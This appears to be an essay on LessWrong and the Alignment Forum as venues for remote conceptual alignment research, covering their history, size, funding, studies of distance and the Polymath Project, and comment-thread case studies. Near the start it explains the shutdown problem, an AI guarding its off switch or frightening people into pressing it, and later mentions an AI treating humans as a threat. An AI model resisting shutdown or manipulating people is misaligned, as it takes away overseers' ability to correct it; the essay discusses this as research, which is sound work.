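# LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as places for conceptual AI alignment research at a distance

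## What LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are two linked websites where researchers and amateurs publish essays about artificial intelligence and argue over them in the comments. LessWrong, by far the larger, opened in 2009 as a group blog about reasoning well, and people write there on almost any subject. The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and carries only work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. One team in Berkeley, California, runs both sites on one database, and in practice they amount to a single forum.

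Much of what researchers have posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum is conceptual alignment work. It defines problems, introduces distinctions and builds arguments about how AI systems could come to have the wrong goals, mostly without experiments.

If a system can plan and its only goal is to sort as many parcels as it can, it can work out that it will sort none while switched off. That gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. The obvious fix is to give it some credit for being off. Let *w* be the score it expects if it keeps working, and *s* the score it gets if someone presses the switch. If *s* is smaller than *w*, the system still gains by guarding the switch. If *s* is larger, it gains by getting itself switched off, perhaps by frightening someone into doing it. Setting *s* equal to *w* removes both motives, but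 then the system has no reason to keep the switch working.

Researchers call this the shutdown problem, and it can be stated in a paragraph with two algebraic symbols. A reader far from any AI company or university can check each step, find a missing case or propose another repair. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether the systems companies train weigh outcomes this way, and some research groups divide their work into conceptual and empirical parts. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, had two agendas in 2025. The empirical agenda was to study how undesirable personas emerge in language models. The conceptual agenda was to study "safe Pareto improvements", roughly, changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no party worse off, as a way to prevent catastrophic conflict.

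### From a mailing list to two websites

Some of this discussion is older than either site. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, ran a mailing list called SL4 where a small group argued about superhuman AI and its dangers. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers for a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and used the Overcoming Bias essays as its first content.

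The site then declined, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, started a separate blog. Posts became fewer and worse, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of its peak. Some people declared the site dead, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, written by its present team. In 2017 a group led by Oliver Habryka took over the site, which only volunteers had maintained, and rewrote its software. They relaunched it late that year as LessWrong 2.0, with its first full-time developers, and activity recovered.

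Meanwhile, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, ran a small site for technical alignment research called the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Pablo (2022), an editor of the EA Forum's wiki, dates it to around 2015 and cites a post from that March welcoming new contributors. The LessWrong team announced a beta version of the AI Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. On launch day, Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the new site would replace MIRI's. The two teams imported the old posts and arranged for the old links to keep working.

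### Posts, comments and the rest

Both sites are made up of posts, essays that each have their own page and can run from a few lines to the length of a short book. Readers comment underneath and can reply to each other's comments, so one post may have several separate arguments under it. Readers also vote, which gives posts, comments and users a score called karma.

A sequence is an ordered series of posts, meant to be read as one work. The form goes back to Yudkowsky's first essays, and the Alignment Forum's team leaned on it at the launch, releasing about one post a day from three new sequences. In 2021 the team published a page of questions and answers, *Welcome & FAQ!*. To the question *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* it answered with four sequences:

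- *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI
- *Iterated Amplification*, by Paul Christiano
- *Value Learning*, by Rohin Shah
- *AGI Safety from First Principles*, by Richard Ngo

One newcomer took that list literally in late 2021 and began at the top. In a later comment under the FAQ, this reader called *Embedded Agency* a confusing introduction and said that for some time they had seen no pointers to anything important beyond the four items listed. Another commenter noted that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. These are only two comments, but the list had become outdated, and a reading list may be the only guidance available to someone with no colleagues in the field.

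A pingback is an automatic record that one forum post links to another. *A Brief History of LessWrong* has six below its text, each with a date and a score. Two of them lead to copies of the same essay, one on LessWrong and one on the EA Forum. Readers can use pingbacks to trace who picked up an idea and when, which is harder to do with a conversation in an office. But a link may signal agreement, dismissal or politeness, and a writer who uses an idea without linking to its source creates no pingback.

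Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too, where any registered user can reply. Nothing posted on LessWrong automatically appears on the Alignment Forum, and a member or moderator has to promote a LessWrong post for it to show there. The same post can therefore have a short thread on the Alignment Forum and a much longer one on LessWrong.

### What the founders wanted

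In the launch statement reproduced in the EA Forum entry, the founders of the Alignment Forum said that their first priority was averting catastrophe from unaligned AI, and that the best way they could see to help was to build a single online hub. The word "hub" more often means a place where many researchers in one field work close enough to talk every day. Alignment researchers were spread over many organisations and held very different views of the problem, and they needed to coordinate and agree on standards for good work.

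The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal for this. They chose a website because they expected it to allow peer review that was "much faster and more comprehensive". In the 2021 FAQ, the team explained that a post appears immediately, many readers help rate it, and anyone can pass it on with a link.

The claim that the forum is faster is easy to accept, since journals commonly take months. It was less certain that the forum would be "more comprehensive", because a referee who agrees to review a paper has to read it, while visitors to a website can skip it or vote with one click. Demand for the older institutions also continued, and alignment researchers have since started a conference journal, the Proceedings of ILIAD, to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia.

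The founders also wanted to attract newcomers. Habryka wrote that specialists need to talk to each other without explaining everything, but that a field that only does this gives new people no way to join or prove themselves. The team therefore had Alignment Forum content copied automatically to LessWrong, so that established researchers could talk among themselves on the Forum while everyone else read and replied on LessWrong. In the FAQ, the team told people without professional or social ties to the institutions where alignment researchers work that LessWrong was the best place to start contributing. The team also hoped that the Alignment Forum would become the field's archive and library.

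The founders' rule of thumb was that any thought worth raising with someone at a research workshop, or with a colleague in one's lab, was welcome as a post or comment. Contributions therefore needed little polish but quite a lot of shared background. Such half-finished talk normally depends on people knowing each other. A colleague has usually read the same papers and remembers last week's conversation, while a stranger on another continent may have done neither.

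### How large the forum is, and who pays for it

The newest full count comes from *lesswrong 260509*, a dataset that people outside the team collected from the public site in May 2026. It holds 45,933 LessWrong posts by 6,581 accounts and 906,338 comments by 22,139 accounts. The true totals are higher, since the dataset leaves out unlisted posts and "shortform", the brief notes that users write outside full posts. These figures can't serve as a measure of alignment research, because they cover every subject since the beginning, from rationality to meetup announcements, and include the material from Overcoming Bias.

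Long public arguments do happen on LessWrong, but most posts don't get one. The average post has 19.7 comments, but the median is four, and about a quarter of posts have none. The longest thread has 2,001 comments. Authorship is also uneven, with five authors, led by Yudkowsky, accounting for nearly a tenth of all posts.

Active users are harder to count, and the total depends heavily on the definition. The operator's rough estimate in late 2024 was 3,000 to 30,000. Google Analytics recorded about 4.2 million visitors to LessWrong in 2025, but AI agents browsing the web have probably inflated that number.

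A small group of writers can noticeably increase the number of posts on LessWrong in a month. Monthly posts rose from 477 to 749 during Inkhaven, a writing residency in November 2025, according to *Metric Haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong*. Twenty-one participants and three imitators drove the increase. The residency took place on the operator's campus in Berkeley, so much of the increase in online writing came from gathering writers in one place.

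The latest count for the Alignment Forum alone appears to be from 2021, when *Welcome & FAQ!* reported about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments in not quite three years, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. This was more than early users had expected. In a survey during the beta, 34 invited researchers predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day.

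The Alignment Forum's figures amount to one post for every 23 in LessWrong's 2026 totals, and one comment for every hundred. These ratios are only a rough guide to scale, because the two counts are five years apart and the Alignment Forum's figures leave out replies that appeared only on LessWrong. According to the FAQ, several hundred researchers had contributed to the Alignment Forum by 2021, but only 50 to 100 people were members who could post without review. Most contributors were therefore probably not members, and had come in through promotion or something similar. The route that Habryka described in 2018 was evidently open to some people, though the count doesn't show where they lived or whom they already knew.

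Lightcone Infrastructure runs both sites. The LessWrong team took that name on 1 October 2021, according to the post list on LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page. It was once part of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and is now a separate charity. An independent board, with representatives from the main alignment organisations, oversees major decisions about the Alignment Forum. In an appeal to donors on the funding site Manifund, Lightcone Infrastructure took credit for growing the two sites to "many thousands of active researchers and writers". Only 6,581 accounts have ever published a full post on LessWrong, so most of those thousands must be commenters, and many are surely not researchers. Lightcone Infrastructure also made the forum's software free for others to use, and the EA Forum runs on it.

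Large donors paid for the early growth. According to the EA Forum wiki, by July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given LessWrong and Lightcone more than $2.3 million, the Future Fund $2 million, and Open Philanthropy $760,000. The Future Fund got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended when FTX collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, no longer makes grants to Lightcone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still contributes, but most donations now come from private individuals.

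That leaves the forum with fairly little money to spare. The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million, most of it meant for LessWrong and related projects. Habryka had estimated that the organisation needed at least about $1.4 million to survive, and expected to shut it down if donations fell short of that.

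## What dense argument is, and how to tell replacing it from adding to it

The founders of the Alignment Forum wanted an online hub for a field that already had a physical one in the San Francisco Bay Area. Such a hub mainly offers conceptual researchers dense argument, which means many quick exchanges between people who share background and keep going until they agree or can state exactly where they differ.

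Suppose two researchers are discussing the shutdown problem in person. One suggests giving the system the same score for working and for being off. The other replies that the system now has no reason to keep its off switch working. The first adds a small reward for maintenance, and the other asks what would stop the system from neglecting its parcels to maintain the switch all day. These four turns take perhaps two minutes. At one comment a day they would take four days, and either researcher could lose interest in that time.

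### The parts of dense argument

The obvious parts of dense argument are fast replies and many turns, and both are possible in writing. Two people at their keyboards can answer each other within minutes, and a thread has no time limit. But a written turn takes more effort than a spoken one, so people may well stop sooner.

Writing can supply shared background rather well. Everyone who reads a sequence meets the same definitions in the same order, and a commenter can link to the exact post an argument depends on. But a writer can't see a reader's puzzled face and go back a step.

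Unplanned meetings are harder to replace. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) recounts how Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, whose 2005 paper showed the promise of mRNA for medicine, met by chance while taking turns at a photocopier. That is only an anecdote, but *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked researchers how much the works they cited had influenced them. Work from their own institution tended to influence them more, and the effect was stronger the further its subject was from their own. People apparently learn things from their neighbours that they would never have searched for. LessWrong might provide a little of this, since people post there on almost any subject, but readers still choose what to click on.

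Dense argument also involves a willingness to voice half-formed ideas. The Alignment Forum's founders invited them, but a bad comment can stay under its author's name for years, long after a bad idea raised over lunch would usually have been forgotten. A newcomer hoping for a job in the field has reason to worry about that.

The last part is a record others can read, and writing is clearly better than conversation at providing one. Nobody who missed the conversation about the switch can check it, and the two people who had it may remember it differently. So in principle writing could supply everything on the list except, perhaps, unplanned meetings, though people who argue in writing may not use it that way.

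### Substitutes, complements and copies

Suppose someone could score a year of conceptual alignment work by its value, under four arrangements. The numbers here are invented.

| What the field has | Value if forum and hub are substitutes | Value if they are complements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Forum alone | 4 | 4 |
| Hub alone | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 7 | 12 |

Two things are substitutes if having one lowers the gain from the other, and complements if having one raises it. Without a hub, the forum adds 4 in either column. With a hub, it adds 1 in the first column (7 − 6) and 6 in the second (12 − 6). Likewise, the hub adds 6 without the forum, but with the forum it adds 3 in the first column and 8 in the second. If both together gave exactly 10, neither would change the gain from the other.

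A donor deciding whether to keep LessWrong running should care whether the forum adds 1 or 6. A researcher in Warsaw who already reads the forum and is wondering whether to move to Berkeley should care whether the hub adds 3 or 8.

Whether a forum reproduces a hub is a separate question, and the answer depends only on the two middle rows. It does if the forum alone is worth nearly as much as the hub alone, and 4 is not very close to 6. Suppose a forum is worth 1 alone, the hub is worth 6 alone, and both together are still worth 6. That forum is a substitute by the definition, but a poor replacement for the hub. A forum worth 5.9 alone would reproduce nearly all of the hub's value, yet the two would be complements if together they were worth 15.

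Nobody has measured any of these quantities for alignment research. Chen and colleagues read the earlier literature on work in general as showing that online contact complemented being in the same place. The two studies they cite for this date from 1998 and 2008, before LessWrong opened.

### Four tests for an idea

We can't observe how alignment research would have developed over the last fifteen years without Berkeley, so the evidence has to come from the histories of particular ideas. We can compare those histories using four tests: origin, exchange, correction and uptake.

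Origin is where people formed the idea. It counts for the forum if they worked the idea out in posts and comments while living far apart, and against it if a group had already settled the idea at a workshop or in an office before anyone posted it. Many cases will fall in between. For example, if someone who lives in Berkeley thinks of a distinction alone and posts it the same evening, that is weak evidence either way.

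Exchange is how fast and how far an argument goes. A good result would be the same few people answering each other several times within days, until they agree or can say precisely where they disagree. A long thread in which a hundred people each reply once to the post and never to each other counts against the forum, because each argument stops after one reply.

Correction is the test of whether objections changed the idea. The forum passes if an author narrows a definition, withdraws a claim or writes a new version in response to a comment, or if someone publicly shows why the objection fails. It does badly if a serious objection goes unanswered while people keep using the original idea.

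Uptake is whether people who had not met the authors used the idea. A stranger finding the idea on the forum and building on it counts in the forum's favor, while use only by the authors' colleagues and friends counts against it. Pingbacks help find possible examples, but someone still has to read the linking posts. This is probably the easiest test to pass, and the least informative about whether the forum can reproduce a hub, because a good journal article would pass it too.

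The tests bear on different rows of the table. If people without access to a hub do well on origin, exchange and correction, that would suggest the forum alone can do much of what a hub does. An idea that began in an office and then spread through posts to people the office couldn't reach fits better with the two being complements.

### What studies of distance have found

The best general evidence on distance and new ideas is *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022), published in Nature in 2023. It analyses 20 million research articles from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020, and counts a team as onsite if all its members were in one city and remote otherwise.

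To separate breakthroughs from incremental work they used a disruption score based on later citations. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If 30 later papers cite a paper but not its references, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, D is 20/100, or 0.2. A positive score means that later authors mostly treated the paper as a new starting point. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 human genome paper scores slightly below zero.

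As the distance between team members grew from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of papers with a positive score fell from 28% to 22%, and for patents it fell from 67% to 55%. Much of the gap seems to come from differences in who works remotely and on what. When Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size and several other factors, and compared each scientist's remote work with their own onsite work, the gap for papers shrank to 20.4% against 19.5%.

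Their results on who does what matter more for conceptual research. The team collected contribution statements from 89,575 papers in four journals. The same scientist helped conceive the research 63% of the time in onsite teams and 51% of the time in remote ones, while the figure for performing experiments hardly changed. Remote teams also tended to leave junior people out of conceiving the research. Two remote co-authors with equal citation counts had a 33% chance of conceiving the research together, compared with 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In onsite teams, the difference in citations had almost no effect. If forum threads work like remote teams, unknown newcomers, whom the founders particularly wanted to attract, will lose the most.

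Chen, Frey and colleagues used the same kind of score but followed teams with unchanged membership as they spread from one institution to several. Spreading out made a team about 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work, compared with an average likelihood of roughly 10%. In the 2010s, the penalty faded and then became an advantage. Chen and colleagues credit better tools, such as video calls and shared documents, and found that being together mattered less where broadband was better. Lin and colleagues report a penalty in every period, so the two papers disagree about the 2010s, the forum's first decade.

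The score itself is also disputed. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) re-examined an earlier finding that small teams produce more disruptive work, and pointed to the score's "severe limitations". In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended that finding and argued that counting citations over only five years can make a negative effect look positive. Both papers are about team size, but if the problem with short windows also applies to distance, it gives some reason to doubt the reversal in the 2010s, because the newest papers had had the least time to collect citations.

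Studies of remote work since the pandemic have found mixed results. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, studied 1.6 million preprints and found that after 2020 co-authors were further apart and papers gathered fewer citations in their first year. They suspect that the loss of face-to-face contact reduced citations, though much else changed in 2020, and Lin and colleagues found that citations rise with distance. *Remote Work* (2026) found that remote work led mobile app companies to produce more major releases and new features, with no loss of novelty. The gains were larger for teams with experience of open-source projects, where people are used to splitting a job into separate pieces.

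Experiments avoid the problem that people choose whether to work remotely. In a 2022 *Nature* study, Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly paired 602 people, who met either in person or by video, and asked them for creative uses for a product such as a frisbee. The pairs in the same room had 15% to 20% more ideas, according to Andrews's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2022). In a second experiment, with 1,490 engineers at a multinational company, the gap was about 15%. The pairs on video were at least as good at picking their best idea.

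Eye tracking suggested a reason. People on video kept looking at their partner on the screen, while people in a room let their eyes wander, and those who noticed more of the room had more ideas. In Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*, Brucks suggested turning the camera off. If that explanation is right, the problem comes from video calls rather than distance, and someone typing a comment doesn't have it.

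These studies are an imperfect guide to public threads. A team that publishes a paper has a fixed list of authors who committed to finishing it, and their addresses don't show how they talked. On the forum, anyone can join an argument and nobody has to finish it. Many participants would also have no team at all without the forum, so a comparison with onsite teams is not very relevant to them. The video experiments are even less like a forum thread, because they had people brainstorm on a live call, while a thread lets people read, think and reply a day later. In terms of the payoff table, these studies mostly compare one way of working with another, and they don't measure what people gain from having both.

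### The Polymath Project

The Polymath experiment in mathematics is a closer comparison. On 27 January 2009, a few weeks before LessWrong opened, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that readers of his blog try to solve a research problem together in the comments. The problem was to find an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, starting with a special case. The theorem is roughly that on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, a player who keeps adding crosses can't avoid making a line for long. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced methods from another branch of mathematics.

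The rules were meant to reproduce several parts of dense argument. Gowers asked for short comments with one thought each, and told people not to go away and calculate on paper, because everyone was supposed to show their thinking. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, a sociological study of the project, places the comments somewhere between talk and polished writing. People thought about them longer than they would have in conversation, but kept some of the tentativeness of speech.

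The first comment arrived after seven hours, according to Prospect's *Go figure*. Over the next 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, totaling 170,000 words. Those figures come from an article by Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen, excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). On 10 March Gowers announced that the group had very probably proved the special case, and that the argument extended to the full theorem.

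Gowers had hoped for a "massive" collaboration and didn't quite get one. Nielsen counted 23 people with notable contributions on the project's timeline, but warned that the timeline is only a rough guide. Six professional mathematicians did most of the work, according to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*. So the best-known success of argument by blog comment relied heavily on people who already shared a background. Amateurs, including a teacher and a priest, did become useful in later projects.

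Barany found a strong bias towards mathematicians who already followed blogs. Others needed luck to hear about the project in time. Barany was studying the history of mathematics at Cambridge while Gowers worked on the proof nearby, but learned of it only that July, too late to take part, from a conversation at a workshop. Participants had to keep up with a large number of comments. Gowers and Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, helped by frequently assessing which approaches looked promising. Ideas that were hard to explain in a comment risked being dropped.

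Later projects show more clearly how fast written argument can go. In "mini-polymaths", people used the same format on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they knew to be solvable. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) reports that 27 participants in one of these found a solution in 74 minutes and 174 comments, or about one comment every 25 seconds. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compared such threads with Polymath's research threads. Comments on the Olympiad problems came faster on average, but the quickest bursts were in the research threads, where a smaller group also wrote a larger share of the comments. Slow replies can be useful too. Prospect suggested that time to think gave younger and less established participants the confidence to join in, which is the opposite of what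 one would expect from the remote teams that Lin and colleagues studied.

Many projects failed. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) reports that several began with as much activity as the successful ones, then stalled as the ideas ran into obstacles and too few people kept paying attention. It also describes an unofficial spin-off that examined a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. Participants reached a strong consensus that the proof's errors were unlikely to be fixable.

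Polymath therefore does very well on exchange, and the P ≠ NP review is a clear case of public correction. Polymath's result on origin is more mixed, because the proof took shape in the comments but most of the work came from a few professionals already well known in the field. On uptake, the format at least spread to strangers. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a programme, running since 2016 and modelled on Polymath, in which participants work on unsolved problems in public.

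Mathematicians also agree on what would settle a dispute, which people arguing about AI alignment mostly don't. Two readers who disagree about a step in a proof can break it into smaller steps until one of them sees the mistake. Readers of the shutdown problem can settle disagreements about *s* and *w* this way, but not disagreements about whether the systems that companies actually build will reason about the switch at all.

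## How comment threads carry an argument

Without proofs to end a dispute, an argument on the forum develops only as far as people are willing to keep replying. Their willingness depends on what they get out of commenting and how much effort it takes.

### Commenting as research

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, defended commenting as a research method in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019). Dai credited their best ideas to taking part in mailing lists and forums, from SL4 to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, but was embarrassed to tell people that the work consisted mostly of commenting on other people's posts. Dai thought that a person who comments a lot does better research, whether or not forums are a good way for a whole field to communicate.

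One benefit of commenting, for Dai, was that it took little effort. It felt more like play than work, while full posts took more willpower. Dai suspected that this benefit was the least likely to hold for other people.

Commenting also helps people learn. Someone who reads a post intending to comment on it soon notices when it relies on something they don't know, and wanting to avoid a stupid question is a good reason to look it up. Wanting to join in also makes people keep up with work they would otherwise skip. Dai had not been following research on counterfactual oracles, which are question-answering AI systems designed to have no incentive to manipulate their readers, but read the latest posts in order to take part in a contest on the subject.

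Commenting can also help people develop and explain new ideas. Dai sometimes wrote an argument for one thread, saw that it applied more widely, and expanded it into a post. By following many threads, Dai also saw many people's partial ideas, and occasionally combined several of them, as with updateless decision theory, or applied one to a different topic. People who comment a lot also learn what other researchers already believe, which makes it easier to explain a new idea to them later.

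This is one person's account, and Dai, who enjoys commenting, might have done just as well in an office. One commenter replied that office conversation offers nearly all the same benefits, which would explain why remote researchers gain so much more from forums than people who already have colleagues to talk to. Dai answered that a forum lets someone follow far more lines of research than any one office contains. The commenter was not persuaded, and pointed out that MIRI, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had roughly 30 to 150 researchers, perhaps as many as were active on the forum, and that workshops and job moves already carried ideas between them.

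Dai still thought the forum was more worthwhile than workshops, partly because people share more half-baked ideas in private, and partly because a reader can skip a dull post without hurting anyone's feelings. The founders of the Alignment Forum, however, had wanted people to post more half-finished thoughts. Dai kept going to some workshops, partly to hear opinions that people don't share online.

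Another commenter pointed out that commenting works well when people can make progress by thinking harder about evidence they already have, but some questions call for new evidence. A census, for example, is a better way to find a city's population than a forum debate. In machine learning, it is often better to build the thing and see what happens. This objection applies less to conceptual alignment work than to most of science.

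### Why researchers at one retreat mostly stayed out

Dai had already seen evidence that few researchers shared this enthusiasm. *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019) opens with a research retreat attended by many alignment researchers. Many of them read some of the posts on the two sites, but the vast majority did not post or comment, or did so much less than Dai would have liked. Dai had not had a chance to ask them why, so listed some guesses.

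Several of the guesses were about feelings. Criticism can seem harsh, downvotes hurt, and it is unpleasant to see the other person in a debate get more votes, or to wait for a reply that never comes. A mistake may also stay on the public record. Other guesses were about the medium. Writing a comment takes more effort than talking, and the answer arrives late.

The replies are better evidence, because people were describing their own reasons. But a reply is itself a comment, so the sample leaves out researchers who never comment.

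Most of the complaints were about time. One person thought talking in person added more value per minute. Quick comments might have helped, but this person expected them to contain errors that readers, unlike listeners, would not excuse. Another felt that readers judged every post against the polished essays of Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. This person also disliked how the Alignment Forum separated members from other users, and did not want karma to pull their research taste towards the LessWrong average. A third said they checked obsessively for responses after posting, and sometimes held back from posting for that reason.

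Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Value Learning* sequence, found that most people on the forum worked from a set of assumptions that Shah didn't share, a problem that faster replies would not solve. Shah called these assumptions "viewpoint X". They included a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which are numerical descriptions of what an agent wants. Shah wrote the first two chapters of the sequence to help readers with this viewpoint understand the thinking behind the third, which gave Shah's own view. The third chapter received fewer votes. Shah expected critical comments from these readers to be of little use, but felt obliged to answer them anyway.

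Dense argument needs shared background, which the forum supplied, but that background was a disadvantage for researchers who had a different starting point. Shah talked to people with similar views outside the forum, many of them at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

Some people preferred writing to talking. One commenter who was "basically thinking alone" wanted more discussion online, and observed that in conversation it is easy to convince other people, and yourself, while you are still confused. Another found it easier to find the source of a disagreement online, because in person someone can keep changing the subject. So the forum seems to suit people who like to work out their thoughts alone before sharing them, and it probably loses many who think best by talking.

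### The argument over impact measures

Shah also described an argument about impact measures that began in a public thread and moved to private messages. Impact measures are meant to stop an AI system from causing large side effects by penalising it for changing the world too much. In 2019 Alex Turner received a grant for his work on one. Habryka, who had recommended the grant, wrote that impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems, and that a variety of other researchers agreed. Turner then posted a question asking people to publicly explain their pessimism, which had evidently spread through private conversations.

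The thread worked quite well. Seven people posted separate answers, including Dai, Abram Demski and Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on a rival measure. Krakovna worried that such a penalty would mostly track things nobody cares about, like the positions of air molecules.

Turner thought that this objection, like many others, rested on a misreading. The measure, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a list of extra goals. For each goal *i*, let *V*ᵢ(*a*) be how well the system could achieve that goal after taking action *a*, and *V*ᵢ(0) how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The penalty for the action is

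|*V*₁(*a*) − *V*₁(0)| + |*V*₂(*a*) − *V*₂(0)| + …

Suppose a robot has two extra goals, keeping a vase intact and reaching a door, and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. If it knocks the vase over, its scores become 0 and 10, for a penalty of 10. If it walks around the vase and ends up slightly further from the door, its scores become 10 and 9, for a penalty of 1.

Turner meant the impact measure to capture how much an action changes what an agent can achieve, but readers kept taking it as a measure of how different the world had become. Turner gave an example where the two differ. One action rotates a vast shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach, and another ruins the Earth while leaving us just enough to survive. If impact depends on which states of the world remain reachable, the rotation has the largest possible impact, since nobody can ever return the world to anything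 like its earlier state. But the rotation doesn't affect what anyone can achieve, while ruining the Earth affects it enormously.

Explaining this idea in comments was slow. Turner wrote that the people who understood it could be counted on two hands. Krakovna listed five phrases in Turner's explanation that were too vague to follow, including "the long arms of opportunity cost". Another commenter tried to translate each one. Shah read the phrases the same way but disagreed with some of the claims. Turner asked which ones, and the comments got longer.

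At that point Shah and Turner switched to private online messages. In a reply to *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, Shah estimated that this got them to the same level of shared understanding about five times faster than more long comments would have. Shah then posted a summary in the thread that separated two ideas that had been confused in the argument. One was a theory of what makes an event matter to someone, which depends on what that person really wants. The other was Turner's method for restraining an AI system, which has to approximate the theory with a list of stand-in goals because nobody can write down what people really want.

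Another commenter asked Shah what had made the difference, suggesting privacy, the chat format with its small text box, the absence of other people, and quick replies. Shah said it was mainly the quick replies. Privacy and the format had helped somewhat, and the absence of other people had not helped at all. In the chat, Shah could simply assert something and explain it only if Turner disagreed, whereas in a public comment Shah would have been expected to answer in some depth and justify each point.

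Both channels were remote, so distance can't explain why one was faster than the other. The comment format slowed Shah and Turner down, because people write a few long, carefully defended comments and then wait. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues could separate the effects of distance and format in their studies of remote teams.

The factor of five is a rough guess about a single conversation, and Shah was comparing that conversation with an argument that never took place. The chat also had a head start, because the public thread had already shown them roughly where they disagreed. The estimate doesn't cover how much faster they might have been in the same room.

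The public thread alone does only moderately well on the exchange test. Krakovna also came to understand Turner's idea much better, and thanked Shah for explanations given "both in the comments and offline". So both people who visibly made progress had help from outside the thread. The thread does better on correction, since objections led to a clearer statement of the idea, which everyone can read. Turner later wrote of not being very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, but this can't be confidently credited to the thread, since Turner cited concerns from the list that had accompanied the original question.

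### What later readers get

Shah called the private chat "uniquely bad" for bringing new people into the field and doubted being able to understand it two months later. Without the summary, nobody outside the chat would have gained anything from it.

A commenter on Dai's essay raised a similar objection to public threads. Two researchers may argue at length and end up agreeing, but leave a long, winding transcript that is not much use to later readers. Dai replied that nothing stops people from turning such a discussion into a post or a paper, and that if they do so too rarely, that is a separate problem with its own solutions. Dai was also unsure whether ordinary research does any better, since most disagreements between academics don't make a publishable paper and so are either never resolved or are resolved without a public record.

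One commenter agreed that people could write summaries but said that in practice they don't. In ordinary research, the disagreement might stay hidden, but when new evidence settles a question, the answer usually appears in a paper. The commenter added that computer science researchers rarely settle a disagreement by talking alone. Conceptual researchers have few experiments to settle their questions, so when a conversation is lost, the answer may be lost too.

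The LessWrong team agreed that this was a problem, and one member expected a serious effort on it within a year. When someone checked back later, little seemed to have changed. The team had tried several tools for condensing comment threads directly and found them all too clunky. It hoped that a wiki, edited transcripts and an annual review of old posts would help instead. One team member also spent hours summarising a well-known post and its comments by hand.

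People replying to *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* suggested that researchers could hire a secretary to take notes on their conversations, and blame the secretary for anything that later looked foolish. The objection was that anyone able to write good notes would soon have more important work to do.

### Publishing the fast version

If quick private exchanges work better but public ones are more useful to others, an obvious step is to hold a quick exchange in writing and then publish it. MIRI did this in late 2021 with a series of text conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him, including Richard Ngo and Shah. The participants talked in a chat channel, others commented in shared documents, and MIRI published the logs with a colour key showing where each passage came from.

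People in a comment thread could agree on terms within a day. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of alignment research, was trying to clarify Yudkowsky's view that an AI system would at some point begin to improve itself catastrophically. At 4:09 one morning Tallinn suggested calling that point "the edge" and what follows "the fall". Before 10:00 Yudkowsky had added "a slide", for an earlier period in which a system improves quickly without necessarily going over the edge. Tallinn accepted all three terms before midnight. That day he also conceded that he had overlooked an obvious reason why an AI system might see humans as a threat, which is that they could build a competitor.

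That is good evidence on exchange and correction, but the participants were a small, invited group who already knew the subject well. The format also didn't keep turns short, as one of Yudkowsky's replies to Tallinn ran to more than a thousand words. Readers could question the participants only in a separate session at the end. The logs were also hard for outsiders to follow, and Shah wrote a summary of the debate for a newsletter.

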